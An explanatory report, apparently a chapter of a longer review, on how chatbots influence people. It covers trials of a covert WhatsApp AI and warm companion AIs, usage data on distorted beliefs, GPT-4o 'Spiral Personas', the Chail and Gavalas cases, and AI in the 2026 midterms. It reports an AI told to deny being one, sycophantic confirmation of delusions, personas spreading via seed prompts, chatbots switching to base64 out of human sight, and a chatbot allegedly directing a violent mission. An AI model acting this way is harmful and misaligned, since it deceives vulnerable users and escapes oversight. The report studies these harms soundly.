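The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and related networks for a study of how people form relationships online. They told each volunteer to chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI instructed to deny being an AI. Both followed the same general plan of steady attention and emotional support, and on the last day each tried to persuade the participant to install an app.

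Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and less certain on a reliability scale and a scale designed for online trust. When asked to install an app, 46% (about ten people) installed the AI's and 18% (about four) installed the human's.

Participants mostly believed that the AI was human, though some briefly doubted it, usually because it seemed to know so much. They had less reason for suspicion than the interrogators in a Turing test, since the researchers had assured them that both partners were people. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

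#### How much weight the numbers can bear

The paper reports the difference in installations as significant, but the difference is only about six people. Every participant received both requests, so the comparison depends on those who agreed to one and refused the other. Under the standard exact test for paired answers, ten installations of the AI's app against four of the human's is significant at the usual threshold only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

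The two requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. Gressel and colleagues note that the human partners lacked the experience and desperation of real scam workers, many of whom are held by force. The human partners also took part as one of their regular work duties, and participants had far less contact with them.

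Every request came after a week of friendship, so we don't know how many of the 22 would have installed a harmless app for a polite stranger on the first day. Some may have assumed the request was part of the study. The ten who left early cited lack of time or interest. If all ten would have refused both apps, the rates would fall to about 31% and 13%.

#### Why the two trials point in different directions

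These doubts are more about the size of the effect than its direction. An attentive AI can plausibly get more people to install an app than a busy human can, and a chatbot that discusses an economic policy only when the subject comes up plausibly changes few minds.

The AI on WhatsApp exchanged messages with each participant for at least 15 minutes a day for a week before asking them to install an app. It asked everyone, so no participant missed the request because the subject never came up. Installing an app also requires no change of opinion, whereas Kalla and colleagues' chatbot had to overturn one. The eight-week trial measured how far a covert chatbot moved people's opinions, while the WhatsApp study compared two persuaders asking for the same kind of favour.

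In a study of 22 people, a modest difference would rarely be statistically significant, so small studies that do report a significant difference tend to overstate its size. With 3,160 people, even a small effect can be measured fairly closely.

The tactic also has a limit in a longer plan. A friend can ask for one small favour after a week without explaining much, but if the same friend asked Ruth to give up eleven Saturdays, she would expect to meet them at the pool.

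### A month with an AI that wants a relationship

Users can also form a bond with an AI that doesn't pretend to be human. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, professed feelings, claimed to have had life experiences and showed a growing interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or UK policy. Because 89% of participants completed the trial, drop-out is much less of a concern than in the WhatsApp study.

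People rated the warm versions of the AI more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points on a 0 to 100 scale after the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions, although most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Over the same month, they came to feel less understood by it.

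Reliance is the most relevant measure for a plan that works through people. It combined how much participants wanted to discuss their problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice and used information it gave them. A warm version of the AI raised reliance by 2.7 points compared with a cold one. The topic of conversation had a larger effect. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, and this gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The score is self-reported and doesn't separate people who acted on the AI's advice from those who only wanted to talk.

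At the end of the trial, Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, a month before, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Saying goodbye is also a small act, and many people are polite to machines.

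#### Wanting it more and liking it less

Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the AI but rated it less likeable and engaging. Kirk and colleagues treat this combination as a sign of dependency. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because they sorted everyone into four groups by whether each measure rose or fell, and chance alone would put some people in each group.

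The difference between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm AI instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had personal conversations with a warm AI instead of policy discussions with a cold one.

Warmth made people feel slightly better after each conversation, but after a month it had made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. People who talked about personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. So people can become more attached to an AI without any measurable benefit to their emotional or social health.

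Participants who had talked to a warm AI for a month also rated their intention to seek AI companionship 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to a cold one. Among participants who had only a single conversation, no such difference was detectable a month later. Willingness to return would help an AI with a long plan, because it could adjust the plan each time the person came back.

People's engagement and attachment peaked when the model was set to half of its maximum warmth, and fell at warmer settings. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was as warm as theirs at just over a quarter of the maximum, and that models were becoming warmer each year.

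#### A belief that repeated contact changed

Over the month, people who had a warm version also became more inclined to think that AI systems in general are really conscious, by 4.9 points compared with those who had a cold version. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance.

Repeated contact therefore seems to have moved this belief when one conversation did not. Kalla and colleagues found the reverse for an economic policy. One explanation is that the warm AI professed feelings every weekday, so each conversation gave users some apparent evidence that it was conscious, whether the subject was a divorce or housing policy. It also didn't need to argue for anything, so users had no claim to dispute.

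If this explanation is right, the beliefs most open to slow influence are those an AI can affect by how it behaves, such as whether it is a friend, whether it is reliable and perhaps whether the user is the sort of person who could run a campaign. Ruth's chatbot could have encouraged that last belief for weeks without mentioning the pool. None of these trials tested this. Consciousness may also be a special case, because most people have no settled view of it.

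Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations had little effect. Participants noticed it, rating how well the AI remembered them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 without memory. Memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious, but it didn't make people like the AI more or improve their well-being. The researchers didn't ask the AI to use what people had confided to get anything from them, but the result is still mildly surprising if you expect an AI's power to come from such confidences.

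Kirk and colleagues' trial supports the first stage of Barnes's companion-bot scenario, the emotional bond, although the bond was modest after four weeks. It provides less evidence about the second stage, influence on the user's opinions, because the researchers varied the AI's warmth but did not give it a cause to promote.

### Openly helping people with a habit

Chatbots that help people eat better or feel less lonely have an openly stated purpose, which their users usually share. Even under these favourable conditions, a change in behaviour is hard to sustain.

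*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a disappointing result from a seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot. Participants logged their meals every day in an app, talked to the chatbot on Telegram at least five times a week and filled in a weekly questionnaire about their mood. One group could ask the chatbot for nutritional counselling at any time, and it also offered them counselling every Friday. The researchers compared the first week with the last. The trial ran in May and June 2024 with models that are now old, and the chatbot sometimes lost access to the meal records, so a current system might do better.

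Feelings also seem to change only slightly. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish with students at several institutions. Compared with the control group, students offered the app became less lonely and felt more that they belonged, but the standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04. The analysis included everyone offered the app, even those who barely used it. This usually gives smaller effects than analysing only keen users, but it is the right way to judge what a system achieves when people are free to ignore it.

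| Trial | Length | What participants knew | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert political chatbot, 3,160 people | 8 weeks | Not told of its aim | Opinion on one policy | 0.034 SD |
| WhatsApp partners, 22 people | 7 days | Believed the AI was human | Installing an app on request | 46%, against 18% for a human |
| Warm or cold AI, 2,028 people | 4 weeks | Knew it was an AI | Self-reported reliance | 2.7 points higher with a warm AI |
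| Nutrition chatbot | 7 weeks | Knew its purpose | Change from first to last week | No clear benefit |

Neither of the two trials that hid something measured sustained action. The eight-week trial measured an opinion, and the WhatsApp study measured a single favour on the last day. An ethics board approved the WhatsApp study's deception on conditions that included constant monitoring, a ban on links and calls, and an immediate explanation at the end. A similar study could run for longer and have the AI suggest something harmless but demanding, such as joining a weekly litter-picking group. The researchers could count how many participants were still attending a month later.

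The nutrition trial did involve some sustained action, though the chatbot's persuasion may have contributed little to it. Participants were supposed to record their meals every day for seven weeks, which is more regular effort than any of the covert trials required. They had agreed to this in advance, and each week the chatbot released a voucher once they had completed the questionnaire. An AI might get the same regularity from strangers more easily by paying them than by befriending them, and most people who are paid for a simple task don't ask who ultimately wants it done.

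## Records of long conversations with deployed chatbots

The trials so far lasted eight weeks at most, and ethics boards limited what researchers could ask of people. People who use a chatbot at home can continue for as long as they like, and a few have gone on to do things that no researcher would be allowed to try to cause. The evidence about these users comes from company logs, users' public posts, and court cases.

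Without a control group, these records can show that something happens, and sometimes roughly how often, but rarely what caused it. Suppose a company's logs show that 1,000 people resigned after discussing the idea with a chatbot. Some had decided before they opened the app, and others would have resigned after talking to a friend instead. The logs also miss everyone who resigned and never told the chatbot. A survey could find those people, but it could not identify anyone who is unaware that the chatbot influenced them. Court records can describe one person's experience in detail, although the first account usually comes from one side's lawyers.

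### How often people let a chatbot decide for them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion.

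Reality distortion means a conversation makes the user's beliefs less accurate. Value judgment distortion means it leads the user to judgments that don't reflect their values, and action distortion means the user's actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write their public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment they submit misstates their position, they have acted against their values even though they understand the facts.

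Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For actions, they measured how far the user had handed over decisions or tasks that involved the user's values. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
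|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last figure is about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations, with a 95% range of 240 to 315. That is about 2% of the conversations that the model rated moderate or severe for handing over actions.

Most of the actions in this group were messages. Users asked the chatbot for the exact words to send to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. In some conversations, the chatbot wrote message after message over more than 100 exchanges and said how many hours to wait before sending them. After sending such messages, some users told the chatbot "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

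These users knew where the words came from because they had asked for them. Anthropic emphasises this in its summary, which describes people as giving up their judgment voluntarily. But someone who receives one of these messages, such as a former partner reading an apology, has no reason to think that a program chose the wording and told the sender when to send it.

Users who acted on false beliefs were less aware of what had happened to them. Some filed documents, ended relationships, moved house or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, people with signs of distorted beliefs gave positive ratings more often than average, while people with signs of distorted actions gave them less often.

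Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message the next day may never tell the chatbot. But if the model that classified the conversations wrongly flagged even five in every 100,000, those errors would make up more than a quarter of the apparent cases of action distortion. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but that is a fairly loose test for something so rare.

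The model also read each conversation separately, so it could detect that a user had sent a message, but not that someone had worked on a project for three months across 200 chats. The study therefore provides good evidence that people act on what a chatbot gives them, but almost no evidence about how long they continue.

### Converting a percentage into people

OpenAI's estimates are per user rather than per conversation. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood). About 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

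Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these rates into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's total of more than 800 million weekly users. For psychosis and mania, the calculation is

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week.

The same calculation gives 1.2 million people with signs of heightened attachment.

These numbers are less exact than they look. With rounding alone, 0.07% could be anything from 0.065% to 0.075%, or 520,000 to 600,000 people. OpenAI gave no margin of error and warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. It also accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 users, a made-up rate, about 240,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. Real cases that the system misses would make the true number higher.

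OpenAI's weekly figures can't be added up over a year, because many of the same people may appear each week. They don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because a service with 800 million users will include many people in crisis whatever it does. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know how often the same symptoms occur among similar people who don't use it. The figures also don't show how many of these people acted on their beliefs.

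### How a conversation can escalate

In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues' model flagged for reality distortion, the chatbot often endorsed a false belief that the user had suggested, but rarely invented one. Some users described a technical glitch or a remark at work and asked whether someone was targeting them. The chatbot replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users then raised a larger suspicion. In most of the flagged conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. By contrast, when users asked the chatbot to make decisions for them, their dependence usually stayed about the same within a conversation.

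As in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot doesn't need a goal of its own, because the user sets the direction and treats each answer as evidence.

Flattery gives the user a personal stake in the belief. Some users in the Claude data thought they were prophets or had been chosen for a mission, and the chatbot agreed. Someone who thinks she alone understands a secret loses more by doubting it than someone who merely finds it plausible. Users also gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a company that trains its chatbot on user approval could reinforce the flattery.

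A chatbot with memory may treat a user's theory from an earlier session as settled, whereas one without memory may question it again. This is plausible but unproven. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, memory had little effect on how people felt about the AI, but the trial didn't involve delusions. Long use makes warning signs harder to detect. OpenAI writes that some risk "only becomes clear over time", because the signs can be scattered across ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needs to strengthen.

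A user's belief about a chatbot leads to sustained action once it gives the user something to do. A person who thinks the chatbot is conscious may just enjoy its company. If she also thinks it is a prisoner she has promised to free, she has work to do the next day and a reason to report back.

### GPT-4o and the people who posted for it

The best-known surge of such projects came in 2025 among users of GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. Many people blamed a version from late April that became notorious for sycophancy. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post drafted partly by an AI, claims that OpenAI's safety team had flagged the problem before the release, and that people who tested the model came back more often. Both claims are second-hand and may be unreliable. OpenAI says GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, is less sycophantic and gives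 at least 25% fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes how some of these users posted online on behalf of characters that had emerged in their chats. Lopez calls the characters "Spiral Personas" because so many of them wrote about spirals. In her composite timeline, a user reports in April that their AI has "awakened". In May the user introduces the AI on Reddit with a long statement in which it claims to be conscious. By June the two have a project, such as a website, a discussion forum or a campaign for AI rights.

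Many of the projects helped the personas spread. Users published "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files for restoring a particular persona later. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. Some users eventually posted almost nothing except text written by the AI, and continued after forums removed their posts.

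If Lopez's description is right, these people worked for months on projects that often began with the chatbot. She thinks most of them would not otherwise have started one. Some also misunderstood where their ideas came from. When they found that strangers had published the insights they had reached with their own AI, they were upset and suspected theft or a leak. A simpler explanation is that the model gave many people similar ideas.

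In one case, two people were relaying messages between their chatbots when the chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that turns readable text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Lopez, who decoded the messages, presumes that the people copying and pasting them no longer knew what was in them.

#### How Lopez gathered her evidence

Lopez searched by hand through what she describes as "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, mainly on Reddit. She gives no count of confirmed cases and found few full transcripts. She could only find people who posted in public, so she missed those who kept their persona private and those who lost interest after an evening. Some of the account holders may also have been playing a role. The post shows that a recognisable pattern existed, but not how common it was or who typically suggested the project.

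She places the surge at the beginning of April, before both the sycophantic release and an update on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats. She therefore suspects an earlier update, on 27 March. The number of vulnerable people can't have jumped in a week, so a sudden surge suggests that something about the model contributed to it. But users were also passing seeds to one another, and a few popular posts could have caused a surge without any change to the model. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Users campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days.

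One commenter on the post objects to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who post an AI's messages because they believe a conscious being needs help are showing ordinary, if misguided, altruism. Lopez replies that many were also motivated by a sense of importance that the AI had encouraged. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, calls the language used so far "fairly descriptive" and asks what the comparison predicts.

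The commenter's explanation has the advantage of not requiring a long-term plan. People will work for months for someone they think they are helping, so the persona only has to keep seeming like someone. Lopez also thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without being deliberate, though she takes seriously the possibility that some personas pursued their own aims.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

A court examined one case in far more detail than forum posts provide. On 25 December 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) draws on Chail's journal, extracts from his chatbot conversations and six days of psychiatric evidence.

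On 2 December, Chail joined Replika, an app on which people create AI companions, and named his companion Sarai. Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

Chail was preparing for his attack before he began talking to the chatbot, so it cannot have talked him into the attack within three weeks, although the chats alone might give that impression. He told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

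The chatbot may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. One psychiatrist, Dr Brown, thought that Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. The prosecution's expert, Professor Blackwood, disagreed that Chail was psychotic but also thought that the app's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions.

Sarai also encouraged him to live. When he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die, it answered that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this reply in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned his plan. An affectionate program that mostly responded to his latest message could easily have produced both kinds of reply without any plan of its own.

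Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital. He found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the offence but had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill.

### The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas

Chail brought his plan to the chatbot, but in a lawsuit filed in March 2026, Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini gave a plan to his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. According to O'Brien (2026), the complaint alleges that Gemini directed Jonathan to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's main airport and to leave no records or witnesses. The plan failed, and Jonathan died by suicide on 2 October 2025.

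ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports further allegations that Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was a conscious superintelligence, that the two were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. It also allegedly told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, which would have given him a reason to distrust someone who might have questioned the mission.

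Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that the complaint covers about two months of use and describes the last four days as a "descent into violent missions". Google responded that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google also said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm. *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that Google designed the chatbot to maximise engagement through emotional dependency.

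If the allegations are accurate, this case is a closer example than Chail's of an AI leading someone into action, because the mission would have started with the chatbot. The full chat log could show who first mentioned the airport and what Jonathan already believed by then, but plaintiffs choose the passages in a complaint to support their claim. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which discusses similar lawsuits against it in California, OpenAI asks readers to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but Chail's case supports the point, because anyone who read only his exchange with Sarai on 22 December would have misunderstood where the plan came from.

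### What the users misjudged

None of these people seems to have mistaken the chatbot for a human. Chail asked Sarai whether it loved him only because of its programming, and the users in Lopez's account told everyone that they were speaking for an AI. They misjudged other things:

- *What the AI was*. Hilliard found that Chail believed the app put him in touch with an angel. Lopez's users often believed that they had woken a conscious being.
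- *Whether its claims were true*. Some Claude users took "CONFIRMED" as proof of a conspiracy, although the chatbot knew only what they had told it.
- *Whose idea the project had been*. The dates settle this for Chail, whose plan was his own. For Lopez's users, the public posts can't settle it, because the project began in private chats.

An AI label would not have corrected any of these errors. A man who believes that he must free a captive superintelligence already thinks he is talking to an AI, and a message confirming this may strengthen his belief that he must free it. So Google's statement that Gemini identified itself as an AI and the allegation about what Jonathan Gavalas believed could both be true.

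Unlike the leaflet student, Lopez's users knew which AI they were working for, but they may have been wrong to think it had wishes. Ruth would be making the same kind of mistake if she came to believe that her chatbot loved the swimming pool and was relying on her to save it.

### Illness and vulnerability as the rival explanation

Perhaps these people were already ill or in crisis, and their conversations with the chatbot only revealed it. Chail's history supports this. He reported hearing voices since childhood, and he also thought he heard voices in the static on his car radio, which clearly did not cause his illness.

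About one in 300 conversations in Sharma and colleagues' sample showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and distortion was more common when users seemed more vulnerable. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors in the accounts she found. The Gavalas complaint itself calls Jonathan a "vulnerable user".

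The link between vulnerability and distortion in the Claude data may be partly a product of the method, because the same model rated both from the same conversation and a single alarming sentence could raise both ratings. Lopez inferred people's circumstances from what they posted and had no comparison group of similar Reddit users without a persona.

Even a strong link wouldn't show that the chatbot was harmless. Suppose a million vulnerable people use a chatbot, and one in 1,000 of them would act on a delusion this year without it, but two in 1,000 do so with it. The chatbot would have caused 1,000 of the 2,000 cases, even though all 2,000 people were vulnerable beforehand. Finding an earlier illness in each person's history therefore wouldn't show whether the chatbot had caused any of the cases.

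Not everyone affected is necessarily ill. Lopez describes psychosis as the exception among the users she found. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ordinary adults became slightly more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious.

Companies could separate the explanations better than courts can. They often test a new version of a chatbot on a random sample of users before releasing it to everyone. If signs of delusion or dependence became more common over the following weeks among users given a more sycophantic version than among other users, prior illness couldn't explain the difference.

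## Campaigns, covert operations and AI agents that give people tasks

The leaflet student, who works for a client he can't see, has real counterparts in two cases that involved no AI at all.

### People who acted for hidden directors

In 2016, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on social media, got Americans to hold political rallies. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in that year's election, described the method in his 2019 report. An IRA employee posing as an American activist announced a rally on a page that already had followers, then messaged the followers asking them to come. From those who showed interest, the employee chose someone to coordinate the event, saying he was busy or lived elsewhere and couldn't attend. Mueller's team identified dozens of these rallies. Some drew hundreds of people,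 and others drew few or none.

The IRA looked for people who already supported a cause and gave them an occasion to show it, so it didn't have to change anyone's mind. According to the 2018 US indictment of the company, it paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck for a pro-Trump rally in Florida, and another to play Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. In Houston, two IRA pages promoted opposing demonstrations outside the same Islamic centre on the same day. The demonstrators on each side were presumably sincere, and didn't know that the same company was behind both events.

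Most of the Americans took part for a day or a few weeks, but a self-defence instructor in New York told reporters that he taught free classes for several months. An IRA persona called Black Fist had hired him in early 2017. He was doing his ordinary job and his pupils learned self-defence, so he had little reason to wonder about the sponsor.

The second case was the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah and Doan Thi Huong, both said they thought they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show. They said men posing as producers had recruited them some weeks earlier and paid them to practise on strangers with harmless liquids.

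When a plan is split into harmless steps, the decisive step is usually still hard to disguise. If the women's account is true, the decisive step here looked just like the rehearsals, because only the liquid had changed. But no court ruled on whether their account was true. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Siti Aisyah in March 2019 without giving a reason, and Doan Thi Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge a few weeks later.

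A language model could do most of the IRA's work, which consisted largely of typing messages. The plot in Malaysia would be much harder for an AI to copy, because men had to meet the women, train them and supply the poison.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI heavily in the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly to make advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, estimates that at least $187 million was spent on AI-generated ads, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost (NHPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Its estimate for 2024 was about $50,000 (CNA, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*).

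Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) explains that some of the ads were deepfakes, realistic videos of things that never happened, while others used AI only to touch up the picture. By mid-October the project's researchers had counted 220 ads, and according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), only 27% carried a notice that AI was involved. Many viewers therefore had no label to go by, although one Texan told NHPR he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake". Leaving out the notice hides how an ad was made, which is different from hiding who wants the viewer's vote.

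The strategists NHPR interviewed thought the ads had not swayed voters, partly because many were absurd, such as one showing a Senate candidate and his allies hiding in a Trojan horse. This was the strategists' impression, not a measurement. A New York University centre cited in UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) suggested such ads are better at mobilising supporters or raising money than at changing voters' choice of candidate. That would fit the petition experiments, in which most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed.

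#### Canvassing by text

Text messages are closer to the conversations that researchers have tested. AI agents that several firms sold to campaigns could answer voters' questions, ask about their concerns and argue for a candidate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts. About 400 recipients, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the agent.

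Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that trains such agents, gives a higher response rate, 5% to 10% of people, in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). But the totals he gave CBS News, over 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, come to about 1.2%. The difference may be because one person can receive several texts, and because someone who replies "STOP" has responded without having a conversation.

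Santalucia also says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour. He described a woman who talked to an agent for 30 to 45 minutes and then told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never shared with anyone. The agent had introduced itself as a digital assistant, so she knew she wasn't confiding in a person, but she may not have known that campaigns can receive full transcripts.

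Parsi's campaign also told voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot. Most states don't require this disclosure, so other campaigns could leave it out. KERA News reports that a human nearly always writes the first text and the AI takes over once someone answers. Without a notice, the voter has no particular reason to think that a program wrote the next text. The longest of these exchanges lasted only hours, and the vendors' figures don't show what anyone did afterwards.

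### Covert influence operations

Influence operations hide more than the midterm ads did, because their readers don't know who is speaking or on whose behalf. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used its models. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (an operation that provokes a government response or a call to violence). Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because they were getting none from other people.

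The operations that researchers found before the midterms did little better. CNA cites the network analysis firm Graphika, which found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from their own circles. According to an October 2026 OpenAI report, a campaign linked to Iran had published about 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025, mostly about US-Iran relations rather than the election. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, was larger. The firm Alethea reported more than 150,000 posts on X and over 1,000 automated accounts used to boost them, but those counts don't show how many people read the posts.

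None of these reports describes people doing anything for an operation, as the Americans at the 2016 rallies did. The IRA built pages with large followings before it asked anyone to attend a rally. AI has made posts much cheaper to write, but the operations in these reports mostly failed to attract large followings.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. He thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Tadepalli adds that experiments remove the difficulty of getting attention, whereas a canvasser has to get it before the person shuts the door. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the largest of those experiments, also says it is unclear to what extent people would have such long conversations voluntarily.

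*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of getting that attention. Its first experiment, with 5,198 people, was about whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that US states charge their residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The video and the chat each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

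The first experiment also tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it poses as a human. The chatbot told half of the people it talked to that it was a human and the other half that it was an AI. On a five-point scale, the difference in persuasion between the two groups was 0.00 points immediately afterwards and 0.02 after five weeks, with a margin of error of about 0.07 both times. This is further evidence that posing as a human makes a chatbot little more persuasive, and it is rare evidence from a period longer than a single day.

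To estimate costs, Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation would win over 5 people in 100, the effect they had measured after five weeks. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot: an ad on Facebook's parent company Meta, the same kind of ad with a $1 payment, and a paid survey site. The Meta ad without payment cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With 5 cents of computing per conversation, that makes $3.68 each, and

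$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that showing someone a YouTube ad costs 5 cents. People watch ads less carefully at home than in a survey, so they assumed that an ad keeps only 1% of its survey effect. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. At 1%, an ad persuades one viewer in 2,000, which costs $100 per person persuaded. The chatbot looks cheaper, but its calculation assumes that it keeps 100% of its survey effect.

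| Route | Cost per view or conversation | Chen and colleagues' cost per persuaded voter | Cost if every route keeps 14% of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad with $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The last column is no more certain than the one before it, because the experts were asked about ads and nobody knows how much of its effect a chatbot keeps. People who choose to talk to a chatbot may pay more attention than people who are shown an ad before a video. Newer models are also more persuasive than the ones in this study. The table does show that the ranking depends on an assumption rather than a measurement.

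The figures for reach are more reliable. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad that offered payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. This rate is in the same range as the response to the campaign texts. The results from these two quite different forms of outreach support Simon's claim that attention is scarce, at least when a stranger asks for it.

### What the midterms can't show

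Tadepalli also argues from the election results that the AI ads did not work. Republicans did most of the spending on these ads, so if the ads had worked, Republican candidates should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

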